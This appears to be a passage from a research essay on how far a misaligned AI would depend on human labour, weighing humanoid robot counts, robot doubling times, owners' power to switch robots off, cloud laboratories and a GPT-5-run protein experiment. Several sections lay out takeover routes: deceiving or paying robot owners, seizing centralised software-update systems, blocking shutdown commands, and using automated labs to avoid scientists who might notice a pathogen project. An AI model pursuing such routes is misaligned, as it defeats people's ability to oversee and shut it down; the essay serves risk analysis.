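| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | about 2 times | People whose office work AI has taken over move to manual jobs |

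The three factors multiply to twelve, which Forethought gives as "about 10X". It calls the note rough and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions, which seems right. The first factor depends on an average worker with an earpiece becoming about as productive as the best worker without one. The second depends on an AI's advice being able to close the gap between average and top firms, but some of that gap must come from better machines and products, which advice alone doesn't supply.

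The third factor raises output by adding people, so a count of helpers has to exclude it. Without it, output per worker rises sixfold at most. In the invented example, the same output would then take 5 million people instead of 30 million, which is still far more than a few thousand. Even the sixfold figure is too high for work that consists of being present. A power station still needs someone in the control room at night, even if its operators become twice as good at the job.

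The effect on skill could be much larger. A technician with ten years' experience can often diagnose a fault that a beginner cannot, but the repair itself may only require removing four screws and swapping a part. An AI could diagnose the fault through a camera and have the beginner do the repair. Lee accepted that an AI could run a society on this kind of unskilled labour long before robots could do everything, though he still thought it would take tens of millions of people.

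Some skills require practice as well as knowledge, so a person who has never welded will make a bad weld however good the instructions are. The IEA finds that applied technical roles, such as electricians, pipefitters and power-line workers, make up more than half of the energy workforce, double their share of the wider economy. More than half of the firms, unions and educators it surveyed reported critical hiring bottlenecks, and it concludes that current uses of AI do little to relieve them. An AI could staff a grid with whoever was available only if its direction considerably shortened the training for these jobs.

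If it did, the workers would lose much of their power to refuse. Grid engineers can make demands because replacing them takes years. If a newcomer taking instructions through an earpiece could take over in a week, an AI would still need as many people on site, but it could replace any who refused. AI direction could also reduce the number of workers needed at scattered sites. A remote mine that now needs an electrician, a mechanic and a pump specialist on call could perhaps manage with one person doing all three jobs under instruction.

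### The smallest population that could sustain industry

People were asking how few humans could run an industrial civilisation well before the question came up about AI. In a 2010 blog post called "Insufficient Data", the science-fiction writer Charlie Stross estimated that maintaining the current level of technology would take at least 100 million to one billion people. Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) quotes his reasoning that civil aviation alone might need half a million specialists, who in turn depend on miners, refiners and the universities that train everyone. Even a specialty that needs only 500 experts has to train 20 new ones a year, plus their teachers and extra trainees to cover dropouts.

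Ten years later, Salotti's *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (2020) put the minimum for Mars at 110 people, about a millionth of Stross's lower figure.

Salotti compares the hours of work that survival requires with the hours settlers have. Some work hardly grows with the population, because a hundred people can share one water system, while other work, such as picking fruit, grows almost in proportion to it. He therefore divides the hours a person living alone would need for each task by a sharing factor, n^α, where n is the number of settlers and α is between 0 and 1. For oxygen production α is 0.7, so 100 people sharing the equipment each spend about 4% of the time a lone settler would. As n grows, the hours required per person fall until they no longer exceed the hours available.

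Salotti seems to have made an arithmetic slip. He says that sleeping, eating and washing take up 41.7% of people's time, but then treats 41.7%, rather than the remaining 58.3%, as the time available for work. Recalculating the minimum from his published tables and inequality gives about 250 people with his stated working hours and a little over 90 with the corrected ones. Both figures are in the low hundreds or below, so the slip doesn't explain the gap between his estimate and Stross's.

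The explanation is what each population has to sustain. Salotti's settlers make iron, glass, simple vehicles and solar cells, and he assumes that they can survive without computers or robots. They would build a modern society only after centuries. Stross wants to keep everything we have now, including smartphones, and *critical mass* (2010) quotes him as saying that few production lines can make their memory chips and few places supply the rare elements. An AI could not run in Salotti's colony because the colony would have no computers.

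Other estimates for Mars differ for similar reasons. *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth* reports a simulation in which 22 people were enough, but success only required the colony to keep at least ten members, or quickly return to that number, over 28 years. Salotti cites a study by Marin and Beluffi in which a group needed more than 98 people at the start to last for many generations on a spaceship, and *Mars Colonization* cites an estimate that a colony needs at least 5,000 people to survive long term. None of these estimates measures how many people are needed to make a computer chip.

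An AI's production stack would be smaller than Stross's civilisation in some ways, because it would not need holiday flights and could drop most consumer goods once it had fed and housed its workers. But looking after workers can still take a lot of labour. In Salotti's colony of 110 people, half of all the work goes into raising children, health care, cooking and other social activities.

The larger saving would be in expertise. Much of Stross's minimum comes from needing enough specialists in every field to pass their knowledge on. *The Tasmania Effect* (Farrell, 2010) cites the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who argue that small, isolated societies can lose technologies they once had, as Tasmania may have done after it was cut off from the mainland. Farrell notes that their case rests more on modelling than on direct evidence. If they are right, the problem applies far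 less to AIs, which can copy a skill exactly and store it without practising it. An AI that had mastered Stross's niche of 500 experts would not have to train 20 successors a year, but it would still need people or machines to do the experts' manual work.

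## Robots in place of manual workers

Machines already do much of the world's manual work. Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. A typical industrial robot is an arm that stands in one place and repeats a programmed movement. It can weld car doors for years, but it can't walk to the next building and change a fuse. Many of the jobs people still do in power stations, mines and data centres also require moving between places and doing varied tasks.

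A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, with or without legs, so that it can work in places designed for people. If humanoids could do whatever a manual worker does, an AI could put them into existing mines and power stations without rebuilding anything. Much of the argument about when an AI could manage without manual workers is therefore about humanoids.

### How many humanoids there are

Estimates of humanoid robot numbers for 2025 range from 7,000 to more than 20,000, largely because each organisation counts something different. The IFR counts about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use, excluding consumer and military models (*Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*, The Business Times, 2026). The research firm Omdia counts more than 13,000 shipped (Fortune, 2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports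 16,000 installed. Interact Analysis gives the highest figure, more than 20,000 produced (*Humanoid robot production surges in 2025 but real-world deployment remains limited*, Inside Logistics).

Counterpoint Research (2026) puts humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 at over 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Another 16,000 shipped in the third quarter, bringing the year's total above 38,000, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). Adding the 16,000 installed in 2025 gives about 54,000 humanoids in under two years, still only about 1% of the number of industrial robots.

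Chinese companies make almost all humanoid robots. The largest, AgiBot, shipped about 9,700 in the first half of 2026, and Unitree shipped more than 7,000. Tesla started making its Optimus humanoid on a production line in Fremont, California, in October. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reports that Elon Musk wants to reach 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, or about a million a year. According to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026), Tesla has not disclosed how many it has built or what they will cost.

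Humanoids now cost about as much as cars. Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for around $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims for $20,000 for the full-sized Optimus (Binder, 2026, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*). *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (City News Service, 2026) puts AgiBot's revenue for the first half of 2026 at nearly 2 billion yuan ($294 million). That is about $30,000 per robot shipped, or less if some of the money came from other products. Some models are much cheaper, such as Noetix's Bumi at under $1,600, but they are designed for interaction and mobility rather than industrial tasks, according to Counterpoint, quoted in Daily Maverick.

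At $30 an hour, a full-time worker costs about $60,000 a year, twice the price of an average AgiBot robot. If a robot at that price could do the worker's job, factories would be buying them by the million. They aren't, so the robots must not be able to do the job yet, or not for long enough.

### Demonstrations, training data and paid work

Counterpoint Research attributes more than 60% of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 to entertainment, data production and research, and another 19% to service and guidance, such as greeting visitors. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and logistics for 5%, together about 4,000 robots.

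By contrast, another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, reports that more than 70% of shipments went to "industrial and commercial applications", according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The two firms may be sorting the same robots differently. For example, a company that rents out dancing robots is a commercial customer, but its robots can't help run a power station. Other counts are closer to Counterpoint's. IDC (2026) put over 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours, and Interact Analysis found that only about 10% of the humanoids produced in 2025 were in real-world use.

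The largest deployments are still outside industry. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026, ITHome reports, while factory and warehouse projects remain at the proof-of-concept stage. Susanne Bieller, secretary general of the International Federation of Robotics, told Reuters that carmakers were running pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants".

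Many of these robots are used for "data production". Companies train control software partly on recordings of people steering robots through tasks, so they need more robots to make more recordings. Tesla's first production robots are going to an internal programme called Optimus Academy. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that 10,000 to 20,000 of them will practise tasks there, because Tesla has no fleet of working robots to learn from as it does with its cars. Tesla could therefore make thousands of humanoids without replacing any workers.

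Some humanoids do ordinary work. AgiBot's G-series robots load machines and assemble parts for makers of consumer electronics and car components. Galbot's robots handle medicines in pharmacies run with the delivery company Meituan, a project that has moved from trial to daily operation. The battery maker CATL put a robot on its line to fit connectors. Kommersant's *IFR* (2026) reports that the robot completely replaced manual labour for that operation, with accuracy above 99%.

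At 99% accuracy, a line that fitted 5,000 connectors a day would still produce 50 bad ones, and somebody would have to find and refit them. CATL's true error rate may be far below 1%, but the robot replaced people in one operation. Taking over a whole job also means dealing with whatever goes wrong.

Kommersant also reports that several robots from the American company Figure AI sorted parcels for about 200 hours without operators stepping in. This is long compared with a demonstration video, though the company itself reported the run. It doesn't measure hours between failures, because one robot could have stopped while the others carried on, and a successful run gives only a minimum for how long the group can last. Two hundred hours is a little over eight days, whereas a data centre has to run for 8,760 hours a year.

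None of the workplaces Counterpoint names in its account of 2026 is a data centre, a chip factory or a power station. These places already have some automation. Chip factories, for example, move wafers between machines on overhead rails. But if Lee is right that their remaining staff are there mainly to fix machines, a humanoid robot would have to start with repairs, which are about the hardest manual work in the building.

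### Hands or brains

Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoid robots do so little useful work. Cotra leans towards thinking the problem is their brains rather than their bodies, which she thinks was also true of self-driving cars. Lee thinks their hands, durability and repair costs are also far from good enough.

How much the 54,000 existing humanoids matter depends on whether they lack good enough control software or good enough bodies. If the problem is software, a better model could let robots that now work as theme-park guides do manual work almost as soon as it was installed. But if their bodies are inadequate, they still couldn't do that work, and an AI would have to wait for a better design and for factories to make it.

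Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, argues that hardware isn't the bottleneck for robots doing manual work, because people can do skilled work through crude hardware. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have used remote-controlled machines to build structures under the sea and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch.

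The software is improving, too. Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Some developers now add a world model, which predicts the result of each movement. Binder reports that current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. This suggests that much of the clumsiness of earlier robots came from their control software, although laundry and boxes tolerate imprecise handling.

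Lee replies that robots find dancing fairly easy because it is mostly physics, but struggle to pick something up without crushing it. A human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, summarised a related argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that engineers lack the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot on it. On this view, the limits of robot hands also hold back the AI that controls them. Collier also gave the usual response, that robots may need different senses from ours, much as self-driving cars use lidar (distance measurement by laser) to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes.

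Robot makers are trying to add a sense of touch. AgiBot's spin-off AgiLink has made over 15,000 robot hands and claims that its newest model is the first with touch sensing over its whole surface. Tesla's engineers are still struggling with the hands of its Optimus robot, which Musk calls the hardest part to design. This is some evidence against the view that only software is missing, since Tesla has a strong incentive to say its hardware is ready. But Tesla needs a hand that is cheap and durable as well as dexterous. Cotra asks whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million. If they could, the problem is mostly cost, and costs usually fall as production grows.

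Remote control is one way to test this for a particular job. A photograph in Global Times' *Unitree's post-IPO results show strong revenue growth* (2026) shows a student at a robotics competition in Hangzhou in October 2026 steering a Unitree G1 by remote control to grasp an object. If a skilled technician could replace a server's power supply this way, the robot's hands would be good enough for that job and only the software would be missing. If she tried and failed, better software probably wouldn't help much. Binder's examples show that people have done some very demanding jobs by remote control. But he says it was worthwhile only where a person could not be present, so it was presumably slower or more expensive than working by hand.

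A robot that passes the test may still wear out quickly. Lee compares a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repairs after a few days. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, or about 1,000 hours. If it lasted only one week, it would cost nearly $180 an hour. ETV Bharat describes reliability as a major hurdle for Optimus, and Musk expects work on its reliability and service life to continue until the end of 2027.

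An AI that wants to do without human helpers may need durable robots more than dexterous ones. Lee thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, if necessary after someone redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. Binder expects robots to have tools mounted directly on their arms instead of gripping them. But even a dexterous robot would leave the AI dependent on people if it needed a human mechanic every week, at least until robots could repair each other.

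Lee also suspects that living bodies may have advantages that steel and plastic can't match. A cut finger heals, and engineers can build aeroplanes but nothing like a bird that lands on a branch. He accepts that enough clever AIs would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades. Cotra answers that AIs might skip conventional robots and develop small, self-copying machines based partly on biology. That would avoid the problem of robots' bad hands, but, like Yudkowsky's scenario, it depends on AI inventing something nobody knows how to make.

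### A specialised machine with a person beside it

Even a good humanoid robot might find few buyers. Lee argues that for most tasks a simpler robot can already do 90% of the work, more cheaply and with fewer breakdowns, if a person puts a box of parts next to it. He expects companies to keep buying stationary or self-driving robots and hiring people to carry, unload and repair.

Some invented numbers show why this arrangement could last. Suppose one worker at $30 an hour looks after ten fixed machines, adding $3 an hour to the cost of each. A humanoid that did one machine's whole job would have to cost less than the machine plus $3 an hour, which is much harder than costing less than a person at $30 an hour. Replacing the worker with a humanoid would save the full $30 an hour, but the worker's job consists of all the odds and ends that robots are worst at.

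Current sales fit Lee's view. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, roughly 85 for every humanoid in the IFR's count. Toyota estimates it might need about 400,000 robots from 2028, but most would be conventional machines, according to La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026). Toyota has not approved a budget for them and is studying how workers and robots can share processes. Companies are making these choices while humanoids perform poorly, so the choices are weak evidence of what companies would buy if humanoids were good.

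Cotra expects physical work to follow the same path as office work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess with specialised software, but then one broad kind of model learned to write essays, answer history questions and code at around the same time. She thinks the remaining physical tasks are so varied that only general-purpose robots could do them all. The comparison is weak because a general model costs almost nothing to copy, whereas every general-purpose robot needs its own motors, battery and hands. A factory that needs only one movement has good reason not to buy a robot that can make all of them.

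Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would be an early sign that he is wrong, even if the robots were not amazing. Shipments nearly quadrupled in a year, so he should presumably be a little less confident. But most of those robots went to stages and laboratories, and Lee means humanoids that can do a growing share of workers' jobs.

Binder accepts that some tasks may resist automation but doesn't think this would prevent explosive growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. By then, he expects, someone would probably have automated the last task as well. This is a reasonable reply to economists who doubt that output could grow so fast, but it is much less helpful to a misaligned AI, because the larger economy would still stop if the people doing the last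 task went home. Binder could therefore be right about growth even if Lee is right that machines would still need a person beside them.

### How fast robots could build more robots

If robots and other machines could do all the physical work of making more robots and machines, their number would grow like a population, without waiting for people to grow up and learn a trade. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar modelled this in the Forethought note on the industrial explosion. In their account, robot factories come after a stage in which AIs direct human workers. The network of mines and factories would reproduce as a whole, with machines making parts for other machines, so no single robot would have to build a copy of itself.

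Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time of this process in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology and AIs that can control a robot as well as people control their bodies.

One estimate of how quickly factories could double their stock of machinery compares their capital with their output. If $1 billion of machinery produced $1 billion of new machinery a year, the stock could double in a year. The note gives American manufacturing in 2022 as $5.4 billion of capital producing $2.6 billion of value. Those figures must be meant as trillions, but only their ratio matters, which gives a doubling time of about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think very capable AI management could make this two to four times shorter. The ratio ignores the cost of human labour, but they think the gain from running factories day and night would outweigh it. They conclude the first doublings would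 take roughly a year or less.

The ratio counts all manufacturing as if it could make factories, but much of it makes food, clothes and medicines, and a biscuit factory can't switch to making motors. The calculation also leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories.

They also estimate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do work worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

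Davidson and Hadshar consider a doubling time of five months too short. The $100,000 price of a robot includes only a small part of the factory's cost, because factories spread that cost over perhaps ten years of output. If the number of robots doubled every year, new factories would have to recover their cost in one year, and that part of each robot's price would rise tenfold. Building factories fast enough would also be expensive, since a factory now takes one or two years to build and a five-month doubling time would leave only weeks. Both added costs become small at a doubling time of around two years, so Davidson and Hadshar raise their estimate to between one and two years. They suggest that cheap AI labour in design and management might reduce it to about a year, though they put less weight on this method of estimation than on the capital ratio.

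The result is about a year in the note's main text but "a few years" at the end of its appendix. The longer figure seems safer for robots built with today's technology, especially since solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which the note cites as precedents, doubled about every two years.

Binder avoids the biscuit-factory problem by using input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. From 2017 American data on 402 industries, he calculates that a fully automated economy could double about once a year if it reinvested everything it made, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If half the output went to people instead, it would double every 20 months. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

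Binder's figure is close to Forethought's, but it isn't fully independent support, because Forethought thanks him in its note for suggesting the capital-ratio method. He also assumes an AI that can do any cognitive work a person can, and argues that it could operate robots too. Anyone who agrees with Lee about hands and repairs will think the calculation describes machines that don't exist yet.

Neither of Forethought's estimates explicitly subtracts robots that wear out. Suppose robots could build enough new robots to double their number every year if none were lost. If each lasted three years on average, the number would take almost two years to double. If each lasted less than about 17 months, the number would shrink. Wear would matter less in Binder's economy, because robots and computer chips make up only a small part of what it produces, and even a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly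 slow it. Using robots that last six months instead of five years would raise their cost roughly tenfold. Robots that lasted only a week would cost about 260 times as much to keep replacing as robots that lasted five years.

The number of robots has actually grown much more slowly than in the models. Davidson and Hadshar note that its latest doubling took six years. At 2025's growth rate of 9%, the number of industrial robots would double in about eight. Binder would answer that today's economy has little reason to go faster, since extra factories would have no workers to staff them and we consume about four-fifths of what we produce. Six years is therefore the doubling time with human workers and ordinary demand. We could expect a similar pace if the full automation assumed in the models never arrives, but this doesn't refute the models.

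Robot numbers could also grow faster as makers gain experience. If robots become twice as easy to build, the same number of them can build new ones twice as fast. Across the economy, production has had to double about three times for costs to halve. Chemicals and hardware have often needed fewer doublings, and some energy technologies as many as ten. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate of robots to double after every one to five doublings in their number.

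Much faster rates may be physically possible. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman suggests that a machine economy might copy itself every few months, based on how quickly living things reproduce. Forethought makes a similar comparison with populations of rats, which can double in about six weeks, and fruit flies, which can double in days. These figures describe the limits of mature technology. The first robot factories would be slower to build because of steps such as waiting for concrete to set.

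### From 50,000 robots to 30 million

An illustrative example makes it easier to see which of these numbers matter. Suppose the world had 50,000 capable robots, and an AI needed 30 million to match the invented workforce of 30 million people used earlier for the AI production stack. The number of robots would have to grow 600-fold:

$$\log_2\frac{30{,}000{,}000}{50{,}000} = \log_2 600 \approx 9.2 \text{ doublings}$$

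How long this takes depends on the length of the first doubling and on whether experience speeds up the later ones. The right-hand column assumes that the growth rate doubles after every third doubling.

| Length of first doubling | Constant doubling time | Growth speeds up with experience |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about 9 years | about 5.3 years |
| 2 years | about 18 years | about 10.6 years |
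| 6 years | about 55 years | about 32 years |

In the fastest case, the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, the next three take three months each, and the remaining growth takes a few days. If this pattern continued, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, so the learning curve must flatten at some point. Nobody knows whether that would happen before or after there are 30 million robots.

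The length of the first doubling affects the total time more than the learning curve does. Learning cuts each total by about 43%, while lengthening the first doubling from one year to six makes the total six times as long. The starting number of robots matters least. With 5,000 robots instead of 50,000, the AI would need 3.3 more doublings, which would add only 3.3 years at one year each. Changing the target number also has little effect. A robot that worked around the clock could cover the hours of about four full-time workers, and needing a quarter as many robots would save two doublings.

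But this example assumes that the starting robots are capable. The world already has about 54,000 humanoids, almost exactly the starting number, yet they can't run the mines and factories that would make more of them. The nine years can't begin until robots can do that work and keep doing it. If Cotra is right, a software advance could make that possible soon with robots much like today's. If Lee is right, it could take decades, and even a very short doubling time wouldn't make up for the delay.

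The number of humanoid robots is growing rapidly, but from a tiny base. People and ordinary factories still build them, often for customers who want a guide or a dancer, so the growth may not mean that robots have started to replace manual workers. Forecasts imply much slower growth in later years. Smart Analytics Global and IDC both expect annual shipments of about half a million by 2030, and Bank of America expects 1.2 million. Even at the higher rate, shipping 30 million would take 25 years. Tesla has a long-term target of 10 million a year from a second factory in Texas, but it has only just begun production in its first.

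The transition to robots could need more people. Binder expects investors to compete for machinery and builders at the start of a robot boom, and thinks more workers might move into factories during it. The economy has few autonomous robots and is short of the machine tools to build them, so he thinks overall production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. An AI counting on robots would depend heavily on human labour during this period.

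### Owners who could switch the robots off

Robots belong to people and companies, who can refuse to lend them, stop repairing them or turn them off. A misaligned AI would therefore need control of capable robots, not just for them to exist. This is a strong objection to any takeover scenario that relies on the robots of 2026. Tesla plans to keep its first robots inside the company, and the Chimelong park could stop recharging its AgiBot guides if they behaved strangely. If robots need frequent repairs, they will stop working once mechanics stay away, even if their owners do nothing.

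A few companies or a single government could also easily cut off much of the world's supply of humanoid robots. Five companies accounted for 86% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, and nearly all production is in China. Even Tesla depends on rare-earth magnets from China, and *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) lists their limited supply among the unsolved problems. But this concentration could also help an AI. If each maker updates its robots' software from one place, an AI that gained control of a few of these update systems could reach most of the world's humanoids.

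The objection is weaker if the owners don't know that anything is wrong. A mining company whose robots dig copper at a profit has no reason to disable them if it doesn't know that the AI is its customer. The owner would then be a deceived or paid helper, and a more convenient one than the miners were. Any of ten thousand miners could notice something odd, talk about it or walk out, but once robots have replaced them, only the few people who run the company can refuse. So robots could greatly reduce the number of people an AI has to deceive or pay, long before they reduce it to zero. Robots that police or fight would reduce it further, since the AI would need neither the labour nor the obedience of human police and soldiers.

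Owners would also find it harder to switch the robots off as people came to rely on them. Shutting down robots that only fit connectors would lose a day's output, but shutting down robots that run the water supply could kill people, so a government might hesitate if the warning was ambiguous. Binder adds that competition makes it difficult to refuse robots, because a country that did so would fall behind one that accepted them. His argument is about long-term bans, though, and doesn't rule out a week-long emergency shutdown ordered by a government. Whether the order worked would depend on who controlled the switch. A person could enforce it by cutting the power by hand, but the AI could block a shutdown command that passed through software it already controlled.

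Owners may have little time to notice how dependent they have become. In the table's fastest case, there are only 400,000 robots after three years and about 3 million, a tenth of the final number, after four and a half. The other nine-tenths arrive in the next ten months.

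## Automated laboratories in place of laboratory staff

Laboratory work needs far fewer people than a power grid does, but those people are harder to replace. A research project may have a staff of only a dozen. They need manual skill, because a slightly wrong measurement or a stray microbe can ruin weeks of work. They also need expensive equipment and suppliers who trust them, since a company that sells synthetic DNA may want to know who is buying it and why.

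A misaligned AI might want a laboratory to develop a weapon or to invent technology that replaces other kinds of human help. Engineered pathogens were one of the dangers that RAND's extinction study could not rule out. Replacing a dozen scientists with robots would remove some of the people most likely to recognise a dangerous project, even though it would hardly change the number of people the AI depends on.

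### How a cloud laboratory handles an order

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers operate remotely through software. Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, launched one on 2 March 2026, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. The company lists more than 70 instruments in the laboratory. A customer submits a procedure in ordinary language, and an AI agent called EstiMate checks whether the instruments can carry it out and quotes a price.

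If the order goes ahead, the procedure must be translated into commands for the machines. Staff prepare and load the materials. Each instrument sits on its own cart with a robotic arm, and a track carries plastic plates of samples from one cart to the next. One machine adds liquids, another keeps the samples warm, and another measures the result. The software records the measurements and sends them to the customer. NPR's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* describes one-armed machines in glass cases, a big screen showing each robot's tasks for the day, and human scientists overseeing the robots.

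Cloud laboratories are much less open in practice than in theory. Ireland (2022), in *Cloud labs and remote research aren't the future of science — they're here*, wrote that in theory they let anyone with a laptop and a credit card use a world-class laboratory. But *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds only a handful that sell their services to outside scientists. Contracts at one of them, Emerald Cloud Lab, reportedly start above $250,000 a year. Each provider has its own software, and adapting an experiment to it takes long consultation with the provider's engineers.

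A RAND paper from April 2025, summarised on RAND's *Terrorism Risk Management* page, covers 15 cloud laboratories around the world, but according to the forum post, most of these are internal facilities that an outside scientist could not use. In a takeover, an outsider could approach only the few commercial providers, but an AI already working for a drug company might be able to use the company's own machines.

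The post also argues that cloud laboratories suit work that repeats one procedure thousands of times but are more trouble than they are worth for small, unusual jobs. This is a serious limitation for an AI trying to invent something, because early research consists largely of unusual jobs.

### GPT-5 and 36,000 mixtures

The best-documented case of an AI running experiments is a collaboration between OpenAI and Ginkgo on the harmless problem of making a protein more cheaply. Biologists can produce proteins without living cells by mixing the machinery extracted from cells with DNA and a few dozen other ingredients. The number of possible mixtures is enormous, and it is hard to predict which will work well. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues asked GPT-5 to find a cheap one. Their test protein glows green, so a machine can measure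 how much each mixture makes.

GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, and a validation program rejected any that the machines could not make. Ginkgo's robots mixed the rest, kept them warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 then received the results, wrote notes interpreting them, and designed the next batch. The six rounds took six months and filled 480 plates with 29,527 different mixtures. The whole project used over 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures, totals that OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) attributes to the six rounds alone.

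The best mixture produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and yielded 27% more protein per litre. Robots did the searching, but these figures come from small tubes that staff tested by hand. In the tiny wells that the robots filled, where less oxygen reaches the liquid, the same mixture yielded only about a tenth as much.

It is also hard to separate GPT-5's contribution to the improvement from the staff's, because the largest jump came in the fourth round, after several changes at once. Before that round, the team gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools, more detailed results and the paper describing the previous record. They had also switched to a better DNA design and improved the cell extract.

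### What people still did

Smith and colleagues write that human intervention was mostly limited to preparing, loading and unloading materials, which is fair for a normal day's run but leaves out much of the work that made the run possible. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the machine procedures, and GPT-5 could only fill in a template with permitted ingredients and amounts. The staff also made the cell extract themselves and ordered large batches of DNA from another company. When GPT-5 suggested new ingredients, people bought the ones they could find, but most of the enzymes it suggested were not on sale.

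Staff also dealt with results that looked wrong. In the first round, copies of the same mixture often gave very different readings. GPT-5 pointed this out in its notes, but staff had to test the ingredients by hand to find that some did not dissolve or flow properly. After they changed how they prepared those ingredients, the typical variation within a plate fell from over 40% to 17%.

Only two of the 480 GPT-5 plates that reached the robots had a basic flaw. In one, a unit conversion error left only sugars in every well, so the plate produced no protein. The error rate was low partly because the validation program rejected flawed designs, and the team had GPT-5 generate twice as many designs as needed to allow for rejections. GPT-5 once tried to fit in so many ingredients that it specified a negative amount of water. Scientific American reports that Ginkgo's technicians noticed and ran the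 experiments anyway at a slightly larger volume.

Ginkgo employs more than 40 of the paper's 52 authors, which suggests that a laboratory with hardly anyone at the bench can still rely on the work of many people. The figure doesn't measure how many people it takes to run the laboratory, because many of these employees presumably built the general system and would not be needed again for each new experiment.

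The project shows that a model can do most of the thinking in a long series of experiments once people have decided what kind of experiment to run. OpenAI acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one production system, and that the work still needs experienced operators. When the team tried one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins, only six appeared in large enough amounts to see in a standard test.

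### Beginners with an AI to help them

An AI without access to robots could instead direct untrained people through laboratory work. The largest test of this idea is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). The trial gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, the use of a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025.

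The participants had five tasks, which used safe materials to test skills that could also be misused. They had goals but no instructions, and nobody was allowed to teach them anything except safety. A group of 76 could use the internet, and a second group of 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

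Three of the tasks formed a core sequence. Four of the people with AI help (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) completed the sequence, a difference far too small to mean anything. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

A trial with only nine successes can't rule out a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI help made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling. People with AI help also got further on average, and a larger share of them reached each of 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked.

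The results only partly support the idea that the beginners failed because a chatbot can't teach people to use their hands. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests that watching a procedure helps more than reading about it. But the core task that seemed to depend most on practised technique, keeping cells alive and growing, went better than expected, with 69% succeeding with AI help and 55% without. The models were much less useful for a task that involved analysing genetic sequences and choosing the right materials, because they lacked the knowledge and often gave wrong answers, a problem that newer models may have reduced.

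The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended. The trial also tested people asking an AI for help, not an AI directing people. Participants decided what to ask, and 40% of those with access to AI never showed it a picture of their work. An AI watching through a camera could point out a mistake that a beginner would not think to ask about. But the trial also made the work easier by supplying the equipment and materials, and it never required anyone to complete a whole project from start to finish.

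Whether beginners can do the work matters less for a takeover than for a lone criminal, because an AI with money and a plausible employer to hire through could recruit trained technicians, as thousands of companies do. Technicians would be more likely to understand what they were making, though, so the main advantage of using untrained people is that they would ask fewer questions.

### From a technician to an accountable customer

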